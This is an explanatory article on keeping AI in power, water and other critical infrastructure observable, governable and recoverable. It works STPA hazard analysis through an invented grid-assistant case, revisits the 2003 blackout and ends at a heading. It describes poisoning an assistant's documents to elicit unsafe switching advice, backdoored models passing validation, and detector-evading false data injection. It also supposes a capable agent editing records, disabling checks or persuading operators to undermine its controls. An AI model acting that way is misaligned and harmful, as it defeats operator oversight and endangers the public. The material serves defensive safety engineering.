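# Socio-technical system safety for AI in critical infrastructure: staying observable, governable and recoverable when the AI is wrong, stale or compromised

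## What AI does in critical infrastructure, and why its safety depends on more than the model

Critical infrastructure consists of the systems a society cannot go long without, such as power, water, transport, health care and communications. In *SoK*, a review from Australia's national science agency CSIRO, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) count a system as critical if its disruption would significantly affect public safety, economic stability, national security or essential services. They add that these systems depend on one another in complicated ways, often contain old equipment and tolerate little failure.

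Much of this infrastructure runs on operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical processes. Information technology (IT) handles an organisation's records, email and billing. If the controller of a chlorine pump fails, the wrong dose can go into the drinking water, which is more dangerous than the wrong bill a failed billing system might send.

Infrastructure operators have used statistical models and automatic rules for many years. The newer technologies are machine learning, in which software derives its behaviour from data; large language models, which produce text in response to requests; and AI agents, which can start actions on their own. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, concentrates on these newer technologies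 because they raise harder safety and security problems when connected to operational technology (OT).

### Where the AI sits

Engineers usually draw an industrial control system as a stack of levels called the Purdue model. For a water tower, the gauge and the pump are at level 0. A programmable logic controller, a small rugged computer at level 1, starts the pump when the gauge reads low. At level 2, an operator watches several pumps on a screen and can overrule the controller. Level 3 covers the whole site, including the archive of past readings and maintenance planning. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks. Readings travel up the stack and commands travel down.

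AI now appears at every Purdue level. Most of the named systems in the table come from *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), an Idaho National Laboratory study of electricity transmission and distribution. The study does not sort its cases by Purdue level, so the table places each system by what it does. The level 1 entry is a general type of system that CISA describes.

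| Level | What is there | An AI use | Advises or acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, meters, valves, breakers | Itron is adding processors to its smart meters so that models can run inside them, for example to forecast load, detect faults or optimise voltage | Forecasts and fault detection inform; voltage optimisation would act |
| 1: local controllers | Devices that regulate one process automatically | Some newer controllers run small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state | Mostly acts |
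| 2: local supervision | Operator screens and control software | Entergy Louisiana's system reroutes power and isolates faults | Acts |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Data archives, maintenance planning, operations support | California's grid operator has piloted an assistant that reads outage reports and relates them to grid data | Advises |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Corporate IT | Southern California Edison's chatbot answers network engineers' questions from manuals and device data | Advises |

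Entergy's is the most striking of these because no person has to approve the rerouting. The system uses smart-meter data to predict which neighbourhood transformers are close to failing, then reconfigures the network or sends a crew. Stewart and colleagues repeat a trade-press account that it has prevented 536 outages and more than 48,000 outage minutes. These figures deserve some caution, because prevented outages can only be estimated. Stewart and colleagues treat the case as an exception, since utilities are still wary of fully autonomous grid optimisation.

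According to CISA, predictive models generally work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the OT network. The kind of AI most likely to invent an answer therefore tends to sit furthest from the machinery. This distance offers some protection, but less than it seems, because a language model's errors can still affect the machinery when people follow its advice. Stewart and colleagues warn that a technical error from the Edison chatbot could have serious consequences, and call for strict validation of its answers.

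### How far deployment has gone

The best-known figures on AI use come from the International Energy Agency (IEA) and cover only electricity. According to *AI for the Grid*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, 70 per cent of the grid operators in the IEA's surveys reported using AI for asset management and planning, 54 per cent for grid development, and only 23 per cent for daily operations such as load forecasting. The operators were sceptical about relying on AI for critical decisions and preferred software that advises. The data probably date from 2024, the year on the chart of utility AI uses in the IEA's *AI for energy optimisation and innovation*, so they may well understate present use. Still, the IEA judged in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026) that the energy sector was not yet taking full advantage of AI. The energy companies it surveyed named a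 lack of digital skills as the largest barrier. Fragmented data and worries about privacy and cybersecurity also held them back.

Surveys may also be incomplete because a manager filling in a questionnaire could easily miss much of the AI in use. Stewart and colleagues describe three ways AI enters a utility: staff build it, the company buys a product that already contains it, or it arrives inside a device such as a meter. Smaller utilities mostly buy it. Thapa and colleagues add shadow AI, which employees use without approval or documentation, for instance by pasting a fault log into a public chatbot.

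Regulators have noticed that they do not know the extent of AI use either. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list every AI use in their operations within 60 days, according to Walton's *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (2026). The utilities must then report twice a year, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026), and a New York official described possible AI failure or misconfiguration as a new category of risk. Con Edison, which supplies New York City, told Walton that it uses AI in customer service, inspections and mapping, and to find equipment problems early. In October, Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel asked their state's regulator for a similar review of each system, its level of human oversight and its vendors. The attorney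 general said he knew that utilities were using AI, but the public record does not show how much, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026).

AI appears to be widely used in planning and office work but much less in live operations, and a few systems act on their own. The inventories may change this assessment, particularly for gas and water.

### Why sound components are not enough

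A socio-technical system is technology together with the people, organisations and rules that operate and govern it. *The Missing Variable* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) lists five characteristics of such systems: their parts depend on each other; they have many parts, with feedback between them; small causes can have large effects; the whole system adapts to change; and it shows emergence, meaning behaviour that nobody could predict by studying the parts one at a time. Because of emergence, accidents can happen even when no part has failed.

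In one case, the fuelling of ships with liquid hydrogen, an AI system predicts whether leaked gas will within 200 seconds exceed the lower flammability limit, the lowest concentration at which it can burn. The warning gives the control-room crew time to act before an automatic emergency shutdown.

Suppose, with numbers invented for the purpose, that the AI misses 1 dangerous build-up in 100 and that a crew watching its own gauges misses 1 in 10. The chance that both miss the same build-up is

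P(AI misses) × P(crew misses, given that the AI misses).

If the crew watches independently, the chance that both the AI and the crew miss a build-up is 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. After some quiet months, the crew finds that the AI is nearly always right and stops looking at the gauges unless the AI gives a warning. The chance that the crew misses a build-up the AI has missed then rises towards 1, and the chance that both miss it rises towards 1 in 100. Up to ten times as many build-ups now reach the last barrier, the automatic shutdown, which has a small failure rate of its own.

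Every component still meets its specification. The AI is as accurate as when it was approved, the gauges work, the crew responds to each warning as the procedure requires, and the shutdown passes its tests. But the crew is no longer independent of the AI, and no component's specification covered that independence. The engineer Nancy Leveson built a theory of accidents around failures of this kind.

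Flehmig and colleagues reviewed the established methods for evaluating risk and found no formula with a term for such interactions. The classic expression lists accident scenarios, each with its likelihood and consequences. They propose adding a factor for "socio-technical alignment" that ranges from just above 0 to 2, where values below 1 reduce the risk and values above 1 increase it. The proposal is hard to use as it stands because they name what the factor should reflect, such as operator training and safety culture, but their case study compares two designs qualitatively and measures nothing. A careful analyst could also include the crew's dependence in the classic expression by using the conditional probability above, but nothing in the expression prompts her to do so.

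### Three ways for the AI to fail

An AI component can let the service down by being wrong, stale or compromised.

An AI is wrong when it makes an error on valid input. Some utilities are interested in neural networks that approximate slow power flow calculations much faster. Such a network could receive correct readings and still propose a dispatch that overloads a line, because a generic model is not constrained to respect the grid's physical limits.

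A stale AI was once right, but its data or training no longer match the world. Load forecasts have traditionally relied on weather and time of day. Stewart and colleagues point out that when a large data centre connects to the network, part of the demand follows computing work instead. A model trained on earlier years will then be inaccurate until someone retrains it. A change in the plant itself, such as a new production process, can also make a model stale. When the mismatch develops gradually, engineers call it drift.

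A compromised AI is one whose data, model or instructions someone has manipulated. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a transmission operator uses a vendor's assistant that draws on manuals, incident tickets and vendor advisories. An attacker tampers with one of those sources upstream, and the assistant then recommends a switching action that is unsafe but plausible. An operator short of time accepts it because it looks consistent with procedure.

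It can be very hard at first to tell whether an AI is wrong, stale or compromised. An assistant could give the same bad advice because someone tampered with the manual it relies on, because the manual is out of date, or because the model misread a correct manual. In all three cases the operator sees a plausible answer in the usual format, and later some sign that the plant's behaviour doesn't match it. Even that sign is ambiguous, since the sensor may be faulty. Telling the causes apart requires knowing which version of the model ran, which data it received and whether either had changed, and often only the vendor can find that out. Testing may not reveal the cause, because a model that someone has poisoned to misbehave under one particular condition can pass validation if the test data never contain that condition. CISA lists the difficulty of explaining a model's decisions among the risks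 of using AI in operational technology (OT), partly because it lengthens recovery.

The right repair depends on what went wrong. Retraining fixes a stale model, but if an attacker has tampered with the new data, retraining can build the attack into the model. Restoring last month's version undoes a bad update but does not help if the plant has changed since. Operators usually cannot wait for a diagnosis, but the first protective step is much the same whatever the cause. They stop relying on the output and keep the service running by other means.

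### Observable, governable, recoverable

That step is possible only if the surrounding arrangement allows it, which is the point of the central question in the CSIRO review published in August 2026. Thapa and colleagues ask whether the socio-technical system around the AI stays "safe, observable, governable, and recoverable" when the AI is wrong, manipulated, stale, compromised or only partially understood, rather than whether a method improves the model's performance in isolation. Their list of definitions has no separate entries for observable, governable and recoverable, so it helps to put each in a form that an operator could check.

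An AI system is observable if the people responsible for it can tell in time what it is doing and whether they can rely on its output. In a control room, this means that if the model started giving bad answers, someone on shift would know before those answers did harm. The time available depends on the process. It is less than 200 seconds for the hydrogen forecast, but may be several hours for a day-ahead load forecast.

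Governable means that identified people have the authority, information, time and technical means to limit, override or stop the AI. For example, the person on duty can take it out of service at any hour without waiting for a manager or the vendor. Thapa and colleagues distinguish nominal authority from effective control. Someone can easily have the authority without the control when software acts in seconds and approval takes an hour. An override is also of little use to operators who are unsure whether they are allowed to use it.

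A system is recoverable if staff can keep the service at a safe and acceptable level without the AI, or return it to that level. A good test is whether the crew has run the service without the AI, at normal demand, in the past year. A written plan is weak evidence that they can, and CISA warns that people who depend on AI can lose the skill of running equipment manually. If Entergy's figures are roughly right, switching its system off would mean more outages, so someone has to decide beforehand what level of service is acceptable while the AI is off.

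A deployment can have one safety property and lack another. Operators can easily switch off a chatbot but may struggle to notice that it has been misreading one manual for weeks. When a model is built into a controller, a fault may be obvious immediately even though nobody on site can remove the model.

The review by Thapa and colleagues covers only security, and only what they call frontier AI, meaning large general-purpose models and the agents built on them. Most of the predictive models at the lower levels of the Purdue stack fall outside that scope. The review's question still applies outside it, because the question does not depend on the type of model or on the presence of an attacker, but the evidence they collected does not always apply.

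That evidence falls into a framework of five risk dimensions. Capability emergence is what AI newly enables attackers and defenders to do. Infiltration pathways are the routes by which a compromise enters, through data, models and suppliers. Cross-system propagation is the spread of a failure from one system to others. Control authority concerns who or what determines the outcome once a system is under stress, and response capacity is an organisation's ability to detect, contain and recover. The evidence is spread very unevenly across these dimensions. Of the 226 records they kept, Thapa and colleagues assigned 157 to capability emergence and only 23 to cross-system propagation, with some records counted under several headings. They caution that the counts reflect what people have published, not how often things go wrong. They suggest that the propagation literature is thin because AI-driven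 failures that cross sectors are difficult to observe and validate.

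## Finding hazards in the whole control structure

Failures that spread through an organisation or between sectors are hard to observe, so operators need a way to look for them before they happen, which engineers call hazard analysis. Older methods mostly start with a part that breaks, so they can easily miss a case like the hydrogen crew that stopped watching its gauges even though no part broke. Leveson designed her method with such cases in mind.

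### Accidents as failures of control

Leveson proposed STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), her theory of accidents, in the early 2000s and sets it out in *Engineering a Safer World* (2016). It treats safety as a problem of control. A dangerous process has to stay within limits called safety constraints. For example, aircraft must keep a minimum distance apart, and a chemical plant must not release toxic gas. An accident happens when the people, machines and rules around the process fail to enforce a constraint. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) count many things as enforcement, including interlocks, maintenance procedures, regulation, insurance and workplace culture.

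One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander. Its software had to cut the descent engines when sensors on the legs detected touchdown, but unfolding the legs also triggered those sensors. Engineers expected these false signals, but nobody wrote them into the software's requirements, and the engines shut down 40 metres above the surface. Every part worked as specified. Thomas (2024) traces the error around the control loop in his teaching slides. False feedback gave the software a wrong process model, which is a controller's picture of the process it controls, and cutting the engines was the correct command under that model.

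The same thing can happen between organisations. A car-rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled them if they moved with the engine off, as they do on a ferry. The device disabled the cars on board, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

Dobbe (2022) applies the theory to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*. He lists four things that any controller, human or software, needs: a goal that includes the safety constraints, a way to act on the process, feedback about its state, and a model of the process. A person who works with AI also needs a model of how the AI behaves. Feedback does most to make a system observable, and the ability to act on the process helps make it governable. A stale AI has an inaccurate model of the process, and Leveson argues that accidents often begin with this kind of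 mismatch between model and process.

### The four steps, worked through in a control room

Leveson built a hazard analysis called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) on this theory. Its four steps are easier to follow on a case, so this section uses an invented one about an AI assistant in a grid control room. Researchers have been designing such assistants for some years. *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) described control rooms that had coped with a changing grid by adding more applications and screens. Thapa and colleagues imagined an attacker who tampers with the documents such an assistant reads. The case here involves an out-of-date note and no attacker.

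Three transmission lines, A, B and C, feed a town that needs 350 megawatts. Each line can carry 400, enough to supply the town alone, but the utility wants at least two in service in case one fails. On Monday a planning engineer writes a topology note, a record of which lines are in service during the week. The note lists line C as out for repair until Wednesday evening and line A as coming out for maintenance on Thursday. The repair overruns and nobody amends the note. On Thursday morning the operator asks the assistant how to release line A. The assistant reads the note but has no access to live breaker positions, and it recommends opening A's breakers.

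If the operator does so, line B supplies the town alone. It carries 350 megawatts, below its limit of 400, so nothing overloads and no alarm sounds. That evening lightning strikes line B and the town loses power.

The analysis starts with losses and hazards. A loss is anything the stakeholders find unacceptable, here a death, an injury or a blackout. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in bad enough conditions. The utility can control how many lines are in service but not lightning, so one hazard is that fewer than two lines supply the town. Another is that a line is live while a crew is working on it. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts not to name components when describing hazards. "The assistant gives bad advice" is a cause, and listing it at this stage would draw attention away from other causes of the same hazard.

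Reversing a hazard gives a constraint: at least two lines must supply the town at all times. A second constraint covers recovery once the hazard has occurred. If the town depends on one line, the control room must find out within minutes and bring a second line back.

The next step is to draw the control structure, with commands running down and feedback running up. At the top, the regulator sets reliability rules and receives incident reports. The utility's managers decide where staff may use the assistant and how many people work each shift, and they see monthly summaries. The vendor supplies and updates the assistant and hears about it mainly through complaints. The planning engineer writes the note and relies on phone calls from repair crews. The operator sends commands to breakers and crews, takes advice from the assistant, and sees live breaker positions on a screen. The bottom level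 contains the lines, the breakers and the sensors that report their state.

The drawing already shows two weak points. No feedback runs from the breakers to the assistant, and the only feedback from the repair crew to the planning engineer is a phone call that someone has to remember to make.

The third step considers four ways in which each control action could be unsafe. The controller may fail to give it when it is needed, give it when it causes a hazard, give it too early, too late or out of order, or stop it too soon or keep it on too long. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, explain that a full description has five parts: the controller, the action, how it is unsafe, the context and the resulting hazard. For example, the assistant recommends opening line A while line C is out, which leaves the town on one line. The context matters most, because the same advice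 would have been right if the repair had finished on time.

| Kind | In the assistant's advice | Elsewhere in the structure |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | No advice to postpone work on line A while line C is out | The planning engineer does not amend the note when the repair overruns |
| Given wrongly | Advice to open line A while line C is out | The operator opens line A while line C is out |
| Mistimed or out of order | Advice to open line A first and restore line C afterwards | The vendor installs an update halfway through a switching sequence |
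| Stopped too soon or kept on too long | Advice to open line A stays on the screen after line C has tripped | Managers end the double-checking of advice before anyone has measured how often the notes are wrong |

The stale note could also lead to a death. Because it shows line C as repaired, the assistant might advise closing C's breakers while the crew is still on the line. Work permits, locks and earthing connections should protect the crew, and analysts would record that the crew's lives depend on these safeguards.

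The last step is to work out how each unsafe action could come about. The assistant might recommend opening line A because the note is stale, as it is here, because it retrieved last week's copy from the same folder, because it misread a correct note, or because someone altered the note. The operator has a screen showing that line C is out, but she might still follow the advice because she is busy and inclined to trust it. Less obviously, she might follow the procedure exactly and run the standard study of what happens if another line fails, but on a planning model that the engineer built from the same note, so the study would pass.

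Leveson and Thomas also ask analysts to consider safe actions that have no effect. For example, the shift manager might suspend the assistant while a printout of its advice is still on the second desk.

These scenarios lead to requirements on everyone in the structure:

- The software compares the note with live breaker positions before it recommends a switching step. If they disagree, it shows the disagreement and makes no recommendation. Advice disappears from the screen when a breaker it depends on changes position.
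- Operators run the study of a further line failure on live data. A crew whose repair overruns tells both the planning engineer and the control room, and the engineer amends the note before the next shift.
- The vendor records which documents and which version of the model produced each answer, gives the utility those records, and installs no update without its consent.
- Managers name an owner for every note, allow the shift manager to suspend the assistant without asking anyone, and check each month how often notes and breakers disagreed. They also accept that maintenance will sometimes have to wait.

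Several of these are easy to test. For example, a trainer can open a breaker in the simulator and see whether the advice disappears. Only the misread note is a fault in the model. A more accurate model would not help with the stale note unless it also had live data to check the note against.

The analysts then go through the steps again, because every safeguard is a new controller that can act unsafely. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies STPA to products that use machine learning, gives the example of an output check that suppresses correct answers. In the control room, one faulty breaker sensor could make the comparison block good advice all day, until the operators ask someone to switch the comparison off.

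### What the older methods find

A fault tree starts from a bad event and works backwards through combinations of causes. Bell Laboratories developed the technique in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile. For the town, the tree would show that supply fails if line B fails while lines A and C are both out. The analyst cannot simply multiply the three probabilities, because the plan put A's outage straight after C's, so any overrun of C's outage would make the two overlap.

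In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists the ways each part of a system can fail and the consequences, then often scores each failure for severity, likelihood and ease of detection. The list would surely include "assistant gives wrong advice", but it might omit a note that was correct on Monday and wrong by Thursday, since neither the note nor the assistant had failed in the usual sense.

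Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios the older methods did and many more, with much less time and money. The evidence from others is more mixed. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) trained 21 students in all three methods and put them in groups of seven. Each group analysed a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system, using a different method for each.

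| Method | Share of safety requirements found | Share of requirement types covered | Mean time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 0.443 | 0.70 | 116 |
| FMEA | 0.326 | 0.60 | 94 |
| Fault tree | 0.231 | 0.30 | 88 |

STPA did best on both measures of effectiveness, but it was the slowest, and its users nearly ran out of the two hours allowed for each task. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first column recall, but its figures add up to exactly 1, so they seem to be each method's share of everything the groups wrote down. If so, students using STPA wrote more requirements, but the figures don't measure how many real hazards any method missed.

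*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applied both methods to a car's forward collision avoidance system and concluded that the results were similar. But STPA missed 8 of the 21 hazards that FMEA, the older method, found. FMEA missed 11 of the 22 that STPA found, according to the list that matches them one by one (the summary diagram gives 9). STPA gave more detailed causes, especially for communication errors. Neither method found a hazard involving human error, probably because the system needs little human input.

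Other comparisons favour STPA. *A system safety approach* (2019), a study of radiotherapy, reports more causal scenarios from STPA than from FMEA. Teikari, who reviewed the methods for nuclear control systems at the Finnish research centre VTT in 2014, noted that in some systems STPA had exposed faults that the traditional methods missed. This evidence supports using STPA alongside the older methods, particularly where software and people interact, but not in place of them. All these trials concerned conventional control systems, so they provide little evidence of how well any of the methods works for AI.

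### What analysts have found in AI systems

Rismani and colleagues tried STPA on a model that predicts sepsis in premature babies, a learning system that sets insulin doses, and image generators for storyboards. They found that the steps carry over but need adapting to how opaque and autonomous the AI is.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to carry out STPA. The hazards it identified include an unlogged model call, results from two model versions mixed together without notice, a report emailed with unresolved errors, and a tampered system description that steers the results. Most of these concern the software and procedures around the model. They suggest that the record-keeping asked of the vendor in the control-room case would be needed well beyond power grids.

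Some of the work deals with more capable AI. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives a constraint that safeguards must match the actual abilities of the deployed model. If the model outgrows them, the system must detect this and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what they can cover. A utility whose vendor replaces the model behind an assistant could adopt this rule almost unchanged, though it would need a way to measure the new model's abilities. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025) uses STPA to study how people could lose control of AI, which, as with the hydrogen crew, can happen without any faulty component.

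When an AI agent uses software tools, anything a tool returns can influence all of the agent's later reasoning. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes using STPA to find the dangerous flows of information and then enforcing rules that make them impossible. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) deals with people who work alongside machines, and looks for missing or unclear feedback, mistaken ideas of how the system behaves, and errors in written procedures. The stale topology note belongs in the last group.

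Infrastructure examples are rarer. *Towards a Systematic Approach for Smart Grid Hazard Analysis and Experiment Specification* (Smith, Piatkowska and colleagues, 2023) applies STPA to voltage control in a local electricity network and combines it with a standard way of describing experiments, so that engineers can test the hazards they identify. Such testing seems useful for AI as well, since an untested scenario may be impossible, or much more common than expected.

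### Objections and replies

Probably the most serious objection to STPA is that it gives no probabilities. It is a worst-case method, and Sulaman and colleagues point out that, unlike FMEA, it has no step for ranking hazards. A utility with forty scenarios and money to fix ten needs a way to choose. Leveson and Thomas reply that a probability of failure assumes random failure, and that software and people do not fail at random. They suggest ranking scenarios by the losses they lead to. That puts deaths above blackouts, but it gives a once-a-century scenario the same weight as a weekly one if their losses are equal. Some of the missing numbers are easy to get. The utility can count how often its notes disagree with its breakers, and a rate of one in ten would justify a different budget from one in ten thousand. It makes sense to find the scenarios with STPA and then measure whichever rates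 can be measured.

The method is also laborious. Rismani's team met monthly for eight months with the researchers behind the insulin system. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) extends the method to cover the model's development as well as its use. This version, DeepSTPA, found hazards that plain STPA missed, but it took longer. Language models may reduce the work. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), a single pass with ChatGPT found only some of the unsafe actions human experts had listed, and early mistakes grew in later steps. Models have improved a lot since then, and Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues report high accuracy on real analyses in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025). However, an assistant that helps write the hazard analysis for another assistant may miss the same things that the other one misses.

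Results also depend on the analyst. Someone who draws the assistant as a controller will consider four kinds of unsafe advice, while someone who draws it as another source of information for the operator may write only "incorrect feedback". *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) offers a formal structure for scenarios, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly to help reviewers spot gaps. That should help with the later steps, but it cannot correct a control structure that leaves out the planning engineer. It would be useful to know how far two teams agree when they analyse the same system separately, but Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's experiment could not show this because no two groups used the same method on the same system.

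The objection to STPA most specific to AI is that the method calls for a description of how each controller makes decisions, and nobody can write one for a large neural network. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to systems trained by trial and error, accepts that analysts must reinterpret the steps for such controllers. One way around the problem is to assume that the model could give any advice in any situation, and to put the constraints outside it. The control-room requirements do this, since the comparison with live breakers works however the assistant arrived at its advice. This approach works less well for an agent with many tools, because the list of possible actions is open-ended and the analyst has to shorten it by limiting the tools.

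### Should safety work start with the system or the model?

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) responds to the International AI Safety Report by 96 experts. Dobbe objects that the report treats safety mainly as preventing harmful model outputs, and so confuses safety with reliability. Facial recognition can work perfectly and still help someone persecute a minority. Weather forecasts are often wrong, yet aviation uses them safely because pilots get live measurements and train for sudden changes. He concludes that no AI model can be safe in isolation, and that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms. In safety-critical settings he would often prefer simpler models or no AI.

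The report is less one-sided than this may suggest. As Dobbe acknowledges, it mentions the need for system safety approaches, and it states that no current method reliably prevents even overtly unsafe model outputs. He complains that its executive summary omits the point about system safety.

There is still a good case for making the model more reliable. Reliability is not strictly necessary for safety, as Dobbe says, but each improvement leaves fewer errors for the other safeguards to catch. If the assistant gives 50 recommendations a day and misreads one note in 100, the operators have to catch a misreading every two days. At one in 10,000, they have to catch one every 200 days. A vendor that fixes a fault in the model also fixes it for every customer at once, including small utilities that will never carry out an STPA.

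The most important reason is that very capable AI could change the control structure, which STPA assumes stays in place while the analyst studies it. An agent with enough access could edit the topology note, switch off the comparison or persuade the operator to go along with it, and the safeguards would then depend partly on how the model tends to behave. Tight permissions reduce this risk, but they do not stop an agent from persuading people. For such systems, training a model not to undermine its controls is itself a safety measure, and the control structure should include whoever is responsible for that training.

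For most present uses in infrastructure, though, Dobbe's order of work seems right, because an operator usually cannot change the model but can change almost everything around it. His preference for simpler tools also makes some sense in the control room. If engineers recorded line outages in a form instead of in free text, a few lines of ordinary software could compare them with the state of the breakers. The strongest point in his favour is that a vendor could test its assistant thoroughly for certification, on thousands of notes, and never discover that at one utility the notes fall behind the repairs.

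## Detecting that an AI is wrong, stale or compromised

While the assistant is in use, utility staff have to notice any faults that the vendor's tests missed, and they have to catch most stale or compromised AI the same way. This can be surprisingly hard even when the utility has all the necessary data. The North American blackout of 14 August 2003 is still one of the best-documented examples.

### How two silent failures hid a blackout

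The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* reconstructs, almost minute by minute, two software failures in the 2003 blackout that affected about 50 million people in the United States and Ontario. One program relied on an out-of-date model, and the other stopped working without anyone in the control room realising. No AI was involved, but AI could fail in the same ways.

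The Midwest ISO (MISO), which coordinated grid reliability for the region, used a state estimator, a program that fits a mathematical model of the network to live measurements. Another program uses the result to work out which further failures would overload a line. At about 12:15 the estimator's solution stopped matching the measurements. A line was out of service, but MISO had not yet set up the automatic link that would have updated the model. An analyst switched off the estimator's five-minute schedule to investigate, corrected the line's status and had a good solution by 13:00. He then went to lunch without switching the schedule back on.

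MISO discovered this at about 14:40, but the estimator failed again because a line in southern Ohio had tripped at 14:02 and the model still had it in service. At 15:09 an operator wrongly confirmed that the line was working, and an engineer spent 20 minutes trying to get the model to work with the line still included. MISO then phoned a neighbouring coordinator, PJM, and learned that the line was out. Its programs were back to normal at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade began.

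Meanwhile the Ohio utility FirstEnergy had lost its alarms. Shortly after 14:14 its alarm program stalled on a single event, and new data piled up behind it. FirstEnergy had not set up an alarm for the failure of the alarm system, so the operators received no alert that it had stalled. At 14:41 the server running the program failed. The stalled program moved automatically to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Automatic pages went to the IT staff, who restarted the main server at 15:08. Diagnostics showed every process running, so they believed they had fixed the problem. They had not told the operators about it and did not ask them whether alarms were arriving. For part of this time the pens on the control room's paper charts drew the last valid reading as a straight line, and there is no sign that anyone noticed.

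Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines tripped after touching overgrown trees. FirstEnergy's operators received no alarm for any of them, but they did get phone calls. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility, AEP, had already reported that a line between the two systems had tripped and come back. A FirstEnergy operator dismissed this as inaccurate or irrelevant because his own tools showed nothing. Nobody told the IT staff that the alarms were missing until 15:42, almost an hour and a half after the last one arrived. By 15:46, averting the blackout would probably have required cutting at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, and even that may have been too late.

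FirstEnergy's computers went on collecting mostly valid measurements throughout. The operators could have checked the system by hand, screen by screen, if they had known they needed to. The state estimator reported that its solution was bad, but a failed alarm program looks the same to operators as one with nothing to report. An AI that warns of equipment faults or intruders has the same weakness.

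NERC, the industry's reliability body, refused to list "the alarm processor failed" as a cause in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) and instead blamed the decisions of people and organisations. This is reasonable in FirstEnergy's case, because its staff told investigators that the alarm program had failed before.

### Inventories and logs

FirstEnergy's IT staff would have known that losing both servers meant losing the alarms, but they did not connect this loss with the people who relied on the alarms. An inventory can record such connections. CISA recommends that operators list their AI components and the components that rely on them. The entry for the grid assistant with the stale topology note would name the vendor, the model version, the documents the assistant reads and the operators who use its advice. It should also mention that the planning studies use the same note, because Thapa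 and colleagues warn that dependent tools can reuse stale information and so delay containment.

Compiling an AI inventory may turn up AI that nobody approved, but it does not detect wrong, stale or compromised answers. Models built into devices are easy to miss, so CISA suggests contracts that require vendors to describe their AI features, if possible with a bill of materials. It also wants vendors to tell customers when they find signs that a product can give improper advice.

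Logs can help an engineer find out why an AI gave a bad answer. CISA asks for a record of inputs, outputs and times that identifies the AI separately from any human or machine account. It makes sense to add the model version and the age of each piece of data, so that the engineer can rerun the same input and compare results. If the previous version of the model handles it correctly, the update probably caused the error. If both versions fail and the input was a week old, stale data are a more likely cause. If a logged document differs from its author's copy, someone may have tampered with it.

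Most of this detection happens after the harm, but software can check the age of the data before showing an answer. A one-day limit would have flagged the topology note, which was three days old on Thursday. An age limit won't catch a model that misreads a fresh note or an attacker who edits one. It can also miss a frozen reading, which may carry a new timestamp, much as FirstEnergy's charts kept scrolling. Checking that readings which normally fluctuate are still fluctuating covers that case.

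The monitor itself also needs to be checked. A scheduler could insert an artificial fault every hour and confirm that an alarm reaches the operator's screen. This test would have exposed FirstEnergy's alarm failure by about 15:15, when only one of the three lines had tripped. The startup diagnostics missed the failure because they checked only whether the program was running.

### Physical limits and independent sensors

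Some outputs are impossible whatever the AI's reasons for producing them. Suppose a water tank has a floor area of 200 square metres, a pump delivers 100 cubic metres an hour and 40 cubic metres an hour flow out. The level should rise by 60 / 200 = 0.3 metres an hour. If the level reading stays steady, an instrument is faulty, the tank is leaking or someone is sending false readings. A few lines of ordinary software can make this comparison without any knowledge of how the AI works.

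State estimators apply the same principle to a whole grid, which is why MISO's estimator could reveal that its own model was out of date. They can also reveal false readings, but an attacker may be able to alter many readings together so that they still look consistent. *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) addresses attacks that learn to do this from recorded data. To detect them, it adds constraints based on the closed loops in the network. In the usual simplified model of a grid, the products of each line's flow and reactance must sum to zero around any loop. On four simulated networks with 14 to 118 nodes, adding these constraints separated normal from manipulated readings better than a purely data-driven detector. An attacker who knows the network and controls enough of the readings could presumably satisfy the loop constraints as well.

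The remedy for that is a measurement the attacker does not control. CISA suggests training staff to check AI output against alternative sensors, such as vibration, temperature or voltage readings, and against their own senses. The sensor has to be independent of the AI in practice, because a second gauge that reports through the same controller can be false at the same time as the first. AEP's phone call was a good independent check, but FirstEnergy's operator rejected it because it disagreed with a system that had stopped working. A useful rule would require someone to inspect the equipment itself or consult a separate source whenever such a disagreement occurs.

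Physical checks can catch all three kinds of failure, but only when the result is physically impossible or unsafe. The advice to open line A was neither, so the control room also needs the comparison with live breaker positions.

### Testing for drift

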